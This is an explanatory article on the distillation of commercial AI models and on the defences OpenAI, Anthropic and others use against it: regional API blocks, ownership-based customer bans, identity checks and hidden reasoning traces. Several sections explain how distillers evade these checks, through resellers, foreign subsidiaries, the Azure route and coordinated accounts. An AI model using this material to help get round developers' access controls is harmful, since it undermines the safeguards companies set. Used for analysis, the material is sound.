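# Regional API blocking and hidden reasoning traces as defences against distillation

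## Distillation, model access and reasoning traces

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models, mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation also works on another company's model if that company sells access to its answers, and this has led to a dispute between the United States and China. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of obtaining that access covertly and training rival models on the outputs. To prevent this, American developers refuse customers in China, use contracts to ban customers from training competing models on the outputs, and hide the reasoning that their models write out before answering. Anthropic also refuses Chinese-controlled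 companies in other countries.

### How a customer reaches a model

A large language model reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of a word. Most people use these models through a website or an app, either free or for a monthly subscription. A business that wants the model inside its own software uses the API (application programming interface), which lets that software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer charges for API use by the token. A request and its answer are called an exchange.

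To send requests to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a customer opens an account and creates a key, a secret code that is sent with every request and links it to one organisation. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each customer has limits on monthly spending and on requests and tokens per minute, all of which rise automatically with use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their clouds, where customers can use the cloud company's login and billing.

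On the direct route, the developer's servers must handle the text of every request, and they also record where it came from. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists the customer's IP address (the number of an internet connection, which gives a rough idea of its location), the type of browser, and the date and time of each request. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that, for certain products and models, a business may have to provide its registration papers, or a person may have to provide a passport or similar document from a supported country and perhaps a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation.

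Developers can sometimes use this kind of data to identify users who hide who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes linking groups of accounts to particular laboratories through IP addresses and request metadata. In one group, the company also found shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

But an IP address only identifies the last machine to connect to the developer's server. If a customer goes through a reseller, which sells access through its own accounts, the developer sees the reseller instead of the customer. US security agencies made the same point about cloud routes and third-party aggregators in an advisory that CyberScoop covered in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Logs also don't record what happens to an answer after delivery, so the developer can't tell from them whether a customer pasted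 it into a report or added it to a training set.

### Training on the teacher's answers

The distiller begins with a collection of requests that call for a skill the student lacks, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends each request to the teacher and stores the answer. It then further trains the student, an existing model, on these pairs to predict the teacher's answer to each request token by token. This is called supervised fine-tuning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build open models, says such a collection usually contains around a million requests and that finding good ones is often the hardest part.

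Training lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the student predicts the stored answers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is the set of stored exchanges, $x$ is a request, and $y$ is the teacher's answer, which is $|y|$ tokens long. The token at position $t$ of the answer is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The student's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, are written $\theta$. The student assigns probability $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to the teacher's actual next token, given the request and the answer so far. If that probability is 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it is 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. The training program repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the total loss.

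*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of distillation from commercial models, uses this loss with an average in place of the sum. It counts only the tokens of the answer, because the student has to learn to answer requests, not write them. The formula requires no access to the teacher's internals, only the text that API customers receive.

The method that gave distillation its name needed more than text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with classifiers, networks that assign a probability to every label on a fixed list, and they trained the student on the whole list of probabilities. Their reason was that wrong answers carry information. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot, and a student that sees both figures learns something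 about how the teacher generalises. Because a confident teacher squeezes these figures close to zero, the researchers flattened them:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for label $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and $T$ is the temperature. Raising $T$ above its normal value of 1 makes the small probabilities larger.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3"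 when shown other digits.

A language model's labels are its entire vocabulary, and the teacher produces a new set of probabilities over them at every position in the text. An API usually returns only the token the model picked. The sample reply that Anthropic publishes for customers, for example, contains the text and some token counts but no probabilities. The distiller then has to treat the chosen token as having probability 1 and all others 0, which reduces the 2015 method to the supervised fine-tuning described above, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had already trained machine translation students this way, using the teacher's translations of the training sentences. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that even a rival with the probabilities could match them position by position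 only if both models cut text into the same tokens.

Without access to the teacher's token probabilities, the distiller also can't use a newer technique in which the student writes text and the teacher scores each token. According to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on training language models, a student that trains only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake leads to others. In the standard analysis of imitation learning, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the text's length. When the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, the error grows only in proportion to the length. Lambert applies this analysis to language models only by analogy.

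Chen and colleagues recovered part of the benefit from text alone. They showed the student pairs of answers, with the teacher's answer labelled as better and the student's own earlier attempt as worse. With OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four small open models as students, this method matched or beat the best existing ones in 15 of 16 comparisons. Lacking the teacher's probabilities therefore seems to be a modest handicap for a distiller.

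### One problem, with and without its reasoning

Since late 2024, the leading models have worked through hard questions in writing before answering. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. According to Anthropic's customer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude uses it to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. Customers pay for the tokens in the trace even when the developer does not show them.

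The same page uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. Suppose a distiller records only the answer, 21. If "21" counts as one token, the inner sum of the loss has a single term, and training pushes the student to give "21" a higher probability after this question. The student could do so by learning to find common divisors without intermediate steps, which is hard, or by memorising that the answer to questions containing 1071 is 21, which is easy but useless for finding other common divisors.

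Now suppose the distiller records the working as well. Divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the remainder, and repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over:

$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147$$
$$462 = 3 \times 147 + 21$$
$$147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

The last remainder before zero, 21, is the answer. These lines contain about twenty numbers and signs, so the loss has about twenty terms instead of one. The content of the terms matters more than their number. After "462 = 3 × 147 +" only one continuation is correct, and a student that can do a short subtraction will predict it. Each step is small enough to learn, and the steps carry over to other questions. If 462 is changed to 461, the memorised answer of 21 is wrong, but the same method of repeated division gives the right answer, 1.

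Even this working is a tidy summary. In a raw trace, the model might instead start by factorising, find that 1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, multiply the shared factors, and then run the divisions as a check. A student can learn from such a trace how to choose a method and when to doubt a result, which a finished solution does not show.

The bare answer, "21", is still useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for the good ones. The developer needs only the answer to tell good attempts from bad. But a student model that almost never succeeds will receive few rewards, which is one reason to give it traces to imitate first.

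Public training sets show how far practice has moved towards reasoning traces. By Lambert's figures, Stanford's 2023 Alpaca set had 52,000 requests and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per request. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning examples, had 1.2 million requests and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per request. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fine-tuning on leading models' traces as routine for smaller open models.

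### Other work for a teacher

A strong model (the teacher) can help train a weaker one (the student) by grading its answers instead of supplying answers to copy. The student's developer gives the teacher a list of criteria and the student's attempts, then uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lambert estimates that a human judgement of this kind costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a variant in which the distiller also collects the teacher's reasoning by asking it to explain its grades in full.

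A teacher model can also write training tasks. Anthropic reports that some of the covert customers it caught sought tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. The teacher can also clean data by rewriting or filtering material the distiller already has. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert judges that most distillation is of this rather benign kind, where a great many tokens go in and a few good ones come out.

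Anthropic lists grading among the aims of the campaigns it found, but Lambert doubts that anyone trains at scale this way, because the strongest models are too expensive to run as graders and their grades are noisy. He thinks distillation is mainly valuable for supervised fine-tuning. His argument about cost is persuasive for the most expensive models but weaker for cheaper ones. However much grading matters, hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop customers from buying grades, exercises or clean data.

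### Stolen weights, open weights and permission

Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights (its parameters). Someone who steals the weights has the model itself and can run it the same day. A distiller instead trains another model on the original's answers, without access to its weights. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), for example, each student trained on 4,000 of its teacher's answers and received none of the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data. The distiller therefore needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, and ends up with an imperfect imitation. The defences also differ, because a developer can lock away the weights but has to give users the answers, which are the product.

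Regional API blocking and hidden reasoning traces do not protect open-weight models from distillation. Anyone can download the published parameters and run the model, and whoever runs it can read its full reasoning traces and output probabilities. Regional restrictions cannot block the use of a copy already on the user's own machine, though a licence may still limit what the user does with it.

Distillation uses the same training procedure whether or not the teacher model's owner agrees to it. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that large developers often build a big model mainly to teach smaller ones. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open licence, and adversarial when outsiders with covert or indirect access train on the outputs, often against the terms of use. Google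 Cloud uses the term "model extraction", and Anthropic uses "distillation attacks". A neutral name for large, covert collection of outputs is "extraction campaign".

Much activity falls between these extremes. According to Lambert's textbook, builders of open models commonly train on the outputs of closed ones. In his essay, he recalls that American academics once worried a good deal that this would break the terms of service, but that no developer took action against the smaller model builders. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law gives a clear, workable definition of distillation.

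A single request seldom reveals an extraction campaign. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt used in such campaigns, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with complete reasoning. Any office might send a similar prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

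### Where the measures act

A distiller needs an account before it can collect a model's outputs, so one set of measures limits who can use the model. A regional block refuses service to users or traffic located in unsupported countries. An ownership rule extends the refusal to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. Both measures depend on the developer knowing who the customer is, which a distiller can hide by using a reseller or a false identity.

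The distiller trains its model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see it. The developer's only protection at that stage is the competitor-training clause in its contract, which forbids customers to use the outputs to train a competing model. Such a clause should most deter companies that have something to lose in an American court or that could not easily replace a closed account.

The developer can also withhold the raw reasoning trace from its replies. It can return a summarised trace, which is a shortened rewrite, or an encrypted trace that only its own servers can read. Unlike a block, this still affects customers who have successfully disguised themselves, because the raw reasoning is missing from every reply. It also affects honest customers, who pay for reasoning they cannot read.

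## OpenAI's 2024 block on API traffic from China

OpenAI's regional block has covered China since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but software in China could often reach the API until mid-2024, when the company said it would enforce the block more strictly.

OpenAI defines its block by listing the countries it supports, so any place not on the list is unsupported. According to OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, customers who use the services in an unsupported place, or offer access to them there, may lose their accounts. A Canadian company therefore breaks the rule if its app passes OpenAI's answers to users in Shanghai.

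### What the checks can establish

A developer has to infer a customer's location from indirect evidence, mainly the IP address. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* describes an error message shown to people who try to open an account or create an API key from an unsupported place. The developer can also check the IP address behind each API request, but that address belongs to the last machine to connect, which may be far from the user. Google warns users of Colab, its service for running code on Google's computers, that its restrictions depend on the computer's location, not the user's. In Richetin, *API Access Issue from Server in Hong Kong*, a developer in France reported that Google's API rejected the location because the request came from a server in Hong Kong. A request from Shanghai can just as easily appear to come from Japan if it passes through a server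 in Tokyo.

A phone number shows which country's network issued it, but not where the user lives, because people keep their numbers when they move. The developer can send a code to the number to check that the user can receive messages on it.

A payment card identifies the country of the bank that issued it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says that the company blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country or territory. heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese* notes that this applies even when the customer connects from a supported country. A Chinese student in Paris with only a Chinese card would be refused, although OpenAI serves France. A billing address is weaker evidence, because the customer types it in. Anthropic tells customers to make sure it matches the card's country of origin, but a match doesn't prove that the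 customer lives there.

Using several checks together makes a false location harder to maintain. None of them shows what a customer does with the answers or who owns a company, a factor Anthropic began to consider in 2025.

### Hong Kong and the three country lists

OpenAI's list of places where its API is supported had 188 entries in June 2026. Like Google's list for the Gemini API, it included Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Of the two companies, only Google supports Venezuela, and only OpenAI supports Afghanistan and Myanmar. Anthropic also excludes mainland China and Hong Kong but serves Taiwan.

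The developers now differ most over Hong Kong. Caixin's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) reported that Google was opening its Gemini web app there in March, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their restrictions. On December 3 Google added Hong Kong and Macau to the supported regions of Antigravity, its coding platform, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Antigravity 面向中国香港、澳门地区开放，Gemini 4 模型权限与套餐挂钩*. Google's API list excluded both territories in June, but it referred people in unsupported places to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, so Google can still serve a Hong Kong customer whom it refuses through the API.

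A regional block depends little on who the user is. In *菲爾茲獎物理學家科大演講開 Claude 遇地區限制 香港不在支援名單*, 森焱 (2026) reported that during a lecture by the American physicist Edward Witten at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in November 2026, Claude displayed a notice that it was unavailable in the region. Witten was unlikely to be distilling Claude, but the block worked as designed, because Anthropic offers Claude only to customers physically located in a supported region.

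### June and July 2024

Before OpenAI tightened enforcement, it blocked Chinese IP addresses from the ChatGPT website but often answered their API requests, according to developers in Lu, *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some API requests failed, which suggested to Lu that OpenAI knew about the traffic. Other Chinese businesses sent requests through servers they ran abroad, heise online reported. The Chinese government was also discouraging use of ChatGPT. In February 2023, regulators told companies including Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT services to the public, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites.

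On June 24, 2024, OpenAI emailed customers to tell them it had found API traffic from an unsupported region in their accounts. The email, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*, said that OpenAI would take additional measures to block such traffic from July 9 and that customers would have to connect from a supported region to continue. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times (2024) warned that the block could be catastrophic for start-ups whose products were little more than a shell around OpenAI's models.

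The block took effect on the announced date. The developers Lu interviewed said that little had changed except that OpenAI had made its position official, because many of them already avoided connecting directly from China. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) likewise reported that developers with overseas servers saw no immediate effect. Caixin published this two weeks before the deadline, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the stricter checks, but a check on IP addresses would probably miss traffic that already appeared to come from elsewhere. A market in resold access later developed in response to the block.

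### Foreign apps and travellers

Some of the emails went to developers outside China. One such developer described the experience in the OpenAI forum thread *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*. The developer's app ran on Cloudflare Workers, which runs code on servers around the world, usually near each user. After repeated enquiries, OpenAI's support staff explained that part of the app's traffic, probably about 5%, had come from China, Hong Kong and Macau. OpenAI did not identify which of the developer's API keys the traffic had used, as The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* also noted. Support staff also did not confirm whether the developer's changes had solved the problem.

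If people in China were using the app, the developer was offering access there, even unintentionally, and OpenAI's rule applied. OpenAI could see this only because the app's code ran close to its users. If the app had sent every request from one server in Virginia, all its traffic would have appeared to come from the United States. The developer advised others to admit users only from supported countries, which means that OpenAI's customers have to do part of the blocking.

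Other cases look like mistakes. unwire.hk (2024) collected complaints from people who said they had received the warning despite using the API only in supported countries. One reported using it from a server in the United States and locally in Dnipro, Ukraine; another mentioned Spain and Switzerland. These customers may not have known about every use of their keys.

OpenAI warns that customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while visiting unsupported ones. Under the rule, a British consultant visiting Beijing counts as being in China, so refusing access there is correct. But OpenAI says the error can persist after the traveller returns home, until they clear the browser's stored data or use another browser. Honest customers are the most exposed to such errors because they don't disguise their location.

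### Was it meant to stop distillation?

An OpenAI spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was taking additional steps to block API traffic from regions it did not support, but her statement gave no reason for the block (*OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China*, 2024). Bloomberg added that it was unclear what had prompted it. No government had ordered the block, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, although Washington was considering new limits on China's access to AI.

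Observers suggested several motives. Securities Times, as summarised by Yicai, mentioned legal compliance and data security. The Decoder linked the block to the misuse of OpenAI's models for state-backed propaganda and hacking, which the company had reported earlier that year. Lu thought OpenAI might be anticipating American regulation or trying to stop Chinese developers from using its outputs to improve their own models.

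So the link to distillation was not made only in hindsight. But Lu discussed distillation alongside a quite different attack, a partial theft of weights in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini recovered one layer of the parameters of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Lu also found little evidence that foreign adversaries were using attacks of this sort.

The block's scope also suggests a broader purpose than stopping distillation. It covered Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and it applied equally to a small app with a few Chinese users and a laboratory collecting training data. The country list was older than the dispute over distillation. A measure aimed mainly at distillers would have to depend on how much a customer requests and what the requests are for. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic explicitly named distillation as one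 reason for tightening its own rules. OpenAI may have had the same worry in 2024 without saying so. On the public evidence, though, it was enforcing a general country policy, and the block became known as a defence against distillation only later.

### The Azure route

Companies in China could still buy OpenAI's models through Azure, the cloud service of Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's largest backer. Lu reported that on June 25, the day after OpenAI's emails, Microsoft's account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat published a guide to moving from OpenAI to Azure. Microsoft told PYMNTS that nothing had changed for eligible customers in China, who would continue to use models running in data centres outside the country (*Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*). It gave the South China Morning Post a similar assurance about Hong Kong (*Microsoft maintains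 AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access*).

OpenAI earned money from this route because its agreement with Microsoft gave it 20% of the revenue from sales of its services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI's departure*. Lu found that customers applied with company details or a work email address, and that some said they used the models to train their own. Microsoft said such training broke its terms.

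Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* reports that in October 2024 Microsoft closed its Azure OpenAI service to individuals in mainland China, citing local regulatory requirements, but kept it open to companies. This is almost the opposite of what a defence against distillation needs. A large technology company may have the staff and computing power to train a competing model on a million answers, but a lone programmer can't do much with them.

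The business has since grown. According to *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in June 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant customers, and all four companies train their own models. Azure's AI revenue in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after growing by 400% the year before. Much of the Chinese companies' spending supports their expansion abroad, so the figures don't measure distillation. Microsoft uses automated monitoring to help prevent customers from building competing products, but it does not watch Chinese customers more closely than others. OpenAI has privately complained to Microsoft that it does too little to stop distillation.

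In November 2026 The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was negotiating about $500 million of additional spending with Microsoft, mainly on OpenAI's models, and that the talks had annoyed OpenAI. According to IT之家's *字节跳动被曝与微软洽谈 5 亿美元 Azure 合同，惹 OpenAI 强烈不满*, Microsoft executives told OpenAI that they had found no evidence of distillation by ByteDance and believed that it mainly used the models for tasks such as software development. This assurance depends on the quality of Microsoft's monitoring, and Microsoft has an interest in making the sale. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance and asked for a briefing.

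OpenAI probably can't close this route alone. Microsoft sets its own policy on selling the models in China, and its licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft negocia US$ 500 milhões em IA com dona do TikTok* (2026). Exame reported on November 19 that Microsoft was negotiating a US$500 million AI deal with TikTok's owner, but that the companies had not announced its completion.

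### Offers to the stranded developers

Chinese model companies began making offers to OpenAI's customers within a day of the emails. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, announced a "special house-moving plan" with 150 million free tokens, enough for 150,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. Of these, 50 million were for its main model, GLM-4, and 100 million for the lighter GLM-4-Air. According to Lu, Alibaba offered 22 million tokens for its Qwen models, while Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time and called its service "the hometown cloud". Caixin reported that Alibaba also promoted Qwen-plus as much cheaper than OpenAI's models. Tencent, SenseTime, Moonshot AI, Baichuan and 01.AI also made offers.

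Many commentators concluded that OpenAI had helped its Chinese competitors. A customer who moves to a domestic model brings revenue that can pay for better models, and may hesitate to depend on an American supplier again. Yicai reported that the ban would make Chinese developers speed up their research and lead more start-ups to choose domestic models. Lu compared the situation with Google's withdrawal of its search engine from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from less than 60% in early 2009 to more than 70% in mid-2010.

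Many of OpenAI's Chinese customers could keep using its models through Azure or an intermediary, so the domestic companies had fewer stranded developers to win over than the announcements implied. Developers had also been paying for unreliable, indirect access to OpenAI, which Lu took as a sign that they still considered its models better. One Chinese outlet estimated that domestic models could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, but Lu could not tell how it had arrived at the figure. Chinese models were improving before the block. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, a 2024 commentary, noted that Alibaba's Qwen2 already led a prominent ranking of open models.

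The argument about lost customers also leaves out that a Chinese developer can gain customers from a block and still lose OpenAI's models as a source of training data. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but fell behind schedule, partly because of later and more effective safeguards against distillation, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

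## Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled customers

A Beijing company can set up a Singapore subsidiary, with its own office and staff, that passes every location check without disguising anything, because its requests come from Singapore and a Singapore bank issued its payment card. In September 2025 Anthropic formally closed this gap with a rule that restricts customers according to who owns them.

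Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions were already using its services through foreign subsidiaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping their parent companies get around American controls. Chinese companies also have ordinary business reasons to be in Singapore. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) says the city promotes itself as trustworthy to all sides. Tencent has increased its investment there, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories.

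### The rule and Anthropic's reasons

The rule bars organisations whose ownership structures subject them to control from an unsupported jurisdiction. Anthropic added that this "includes" entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Majority ownership is therefore enough for a ban, but a company can also be barred without it. For example, a joint venture split 50:50 between a Chinese and a German company is not majority-owned by the Chinese partner, but it might still be barred if that partner runs the business. The rule took effect immediately and also covered companies controlled from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

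Companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic argues that they struggle to resist these demands wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer, which is why the rule is based on ownership instead of location. The legal argument is less helpful in explaining the harm, because a customer has only its own data and Claude's answers, not the model itself. Legal compulsion matters mainly because it could force an otherwise harmless customer to assist with the uses that Anthropic fears.

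One of those uses is military. Anthropic said subsidiaries could build applications that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that many companies were helping the Chinese army adopt advanced technology, for purposes such as designing underwater drones. The Journal's report makes the worry reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any of these companies used Claude for such work.

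The other use is distillation, which could help Chinese companies improve their own models and compete with American and allied ones. An ownership rule addresses this better than a country list because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which The Decoder names among the companies the rule could affect, all train models and do business abroad. The concern about distillation is partly commercial, since a better Chinese model would compete with Claude.

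An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", and acknowledged that some of the business would go to competitors. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told the news agency AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest because Chinese groups were already choosing domestic models. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), which carries the AFP report, notes that Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, so it could afford the loss. But a loss of hundreds of millions implies that Chinese-controlled companies were spending a lot on Claude despite the domestic alternatives. The press reports do not state what period the figure covers or how it was calculated.

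### A worked ownership chain

Suppose a parent company in Beijing owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 55% of a start-up. The Singapore company is clearly over the limit, but whether the start-up is too depends on how one counts an indirect stake.

One method multiplies the stakes along the chain:

$$0.60 \times 0.55 = 0.33$$

By this count, the parent holds a third of the economic interest in the start-up, well under 50%. The other method traces control. The parent has 60% of the votes in the Singapore company, so it decides how that company votes its 55% of the start-up. The parent therefore controls the start-up.

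The methods' results differ more as the ownership chain gets longer. After three links of 51% each, the multiplied stake is only about 13%, but the parent still controls every company in the chain. If Anthropic only multiplied stakes, a Chinese group could escape the rule by adding one or two holding companies.

Multiplication is not always the more lenient method, though. Suppose the Beijing parent owns 40% of a start-up directly, and a Singapore company owns the other 60%. The parent also owns 30% of the Singapore company, and an American company owns the remaining 70%. The parent's total stake in the start-up is then:

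$$0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.58$$

Multiplying the ownership stakes makes the start-up 58% Chinese-owned. But the American company controls the Singapore company and can use its 60% to outvote the parent, so tracing control leads to an American owner.

Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would refuse the start-up in the first example, because the general part covers any company whose ownership structure puts it under Chinese control. It would refuse the start-up in the second example only if "indirectly owned" refers to multiplied stakes, and the announcement does not say whether it does.

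### The current terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its Supported Regions Policy part of every business customer's contract. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules that took effect on November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the rules exclude any entity incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and any entity that people or organisations there control or majority-own. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy.

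Control is still enough without majority ownership, so Anthropic would again refuse the start-up in the first example despite the multiplied stake of 33%. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* likewise describes the test as direct or indirect majority control. Neither account gives a formula for adding up indirect stakes, so the second example remains unresolved. Anthropic can decide such cases itself, because the commercial terms let it suspend a customer whenever it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the policy.

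The newer wording counts stakes held by individuals, while the 50% test of 2025 mentioned only companies. It also excludes companies based on where they are incorporated, so an American carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary is ineligible if it is a Chinese legal entity, even though Americans own all of it. Kommersant reports that Anthropic linked the stricter approach to its preparations to go public, saying it wanted to remove customers who break the regional policy.

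### Identity checks

Anthropic has to know who its customers are to apply the rule. Since April 2026 it has asked some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, carries out the checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask when a user tries certain capabilities or as part of routine platform checks. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number.

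None of the items on Anthropic's published list of requirements directly proves who owns a company. A passport shows a person's name and nationality. A registration number lets Anthropic look up a company, but the register may name only the immediate shareholder, which could be a holding company. The list doesn't include a shareholder register or a declaration of ultimate owners. However, the commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including about their identity, so Anthropic could ask a customer it suspects for more.

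The checks are more useful against customers who hide their location or open many accounts. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two versions of Anthropic's page, one of which listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for banning a user after verification. A distiller who needs hundreds of accounts would also need hundreds of identity documents and faces, although resellers trade in false and borrowed identities.

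OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity in April 2025 before using its advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records and screen the customer for legal and other risks, but it does not state an ownership limit. Customers who fail keep access to the OpenAI services they already had, so the check protects particular products and models rather than the whole API.

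### OpenAI, Google and the cloud platforms

Neither OpenAI nor Google has followed Anthropic. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the sales are legal, although the parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms accused of ties to the Chinese military.

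OpenAI defended its policy of allowing companies with Chinese owners or managers to use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). 김 reports in *오픈AI·구글, '美 블랙리스트' 중국 기업에 AI 모델 제공* that OpenAI also said a company's nationality alone should not decide its access. Google said it serves customers in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and conceded that geographical limits are easy to get round. A Tencent subsidiary in Singapore can therefore be a legitimate customer of OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic must refuse it.

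Anthropic's rule also covers customers who buy Claude through a cloud platform or a reseller. Microsoft has no general ban on Chinese-owned customers and sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance, but it has to help enforce Anthropic's ban when it sells Claude. The same sales team may therefore be allowed to sell ByteDance OpenAI's models but not Claude.

This arrangement did not always work. The Insider's *FT*, a summary of another Financial Times report from 2026, says that companies registered in Singapore bought access to Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and their staff in mainland China then used it over internal company networks. Either the ownership check missed these customers or nobody made one. Anthropic told the newspaper that it works with its partners to find and ban accounts that break the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules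 After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic also said it was the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including their foreign subsidiaries.

### Investors, employees and software built on Claude

A French start-up that is 20% owned by a Chinese fund does not normally fall under the rule. It might if the fund's shares carry most of the votes, or if an agreement lets the fund appoint the board, because the rule covers control as well as ownership. A start-up in which three unrelated Chinese funds own 20% each is harder to classify. Both versions of the rule refer to owners in the plural, which suggests adding the stakes together, for a total of 60%. A strict reading would then deny the start-up service even if the funds act independently and none of them controls it.

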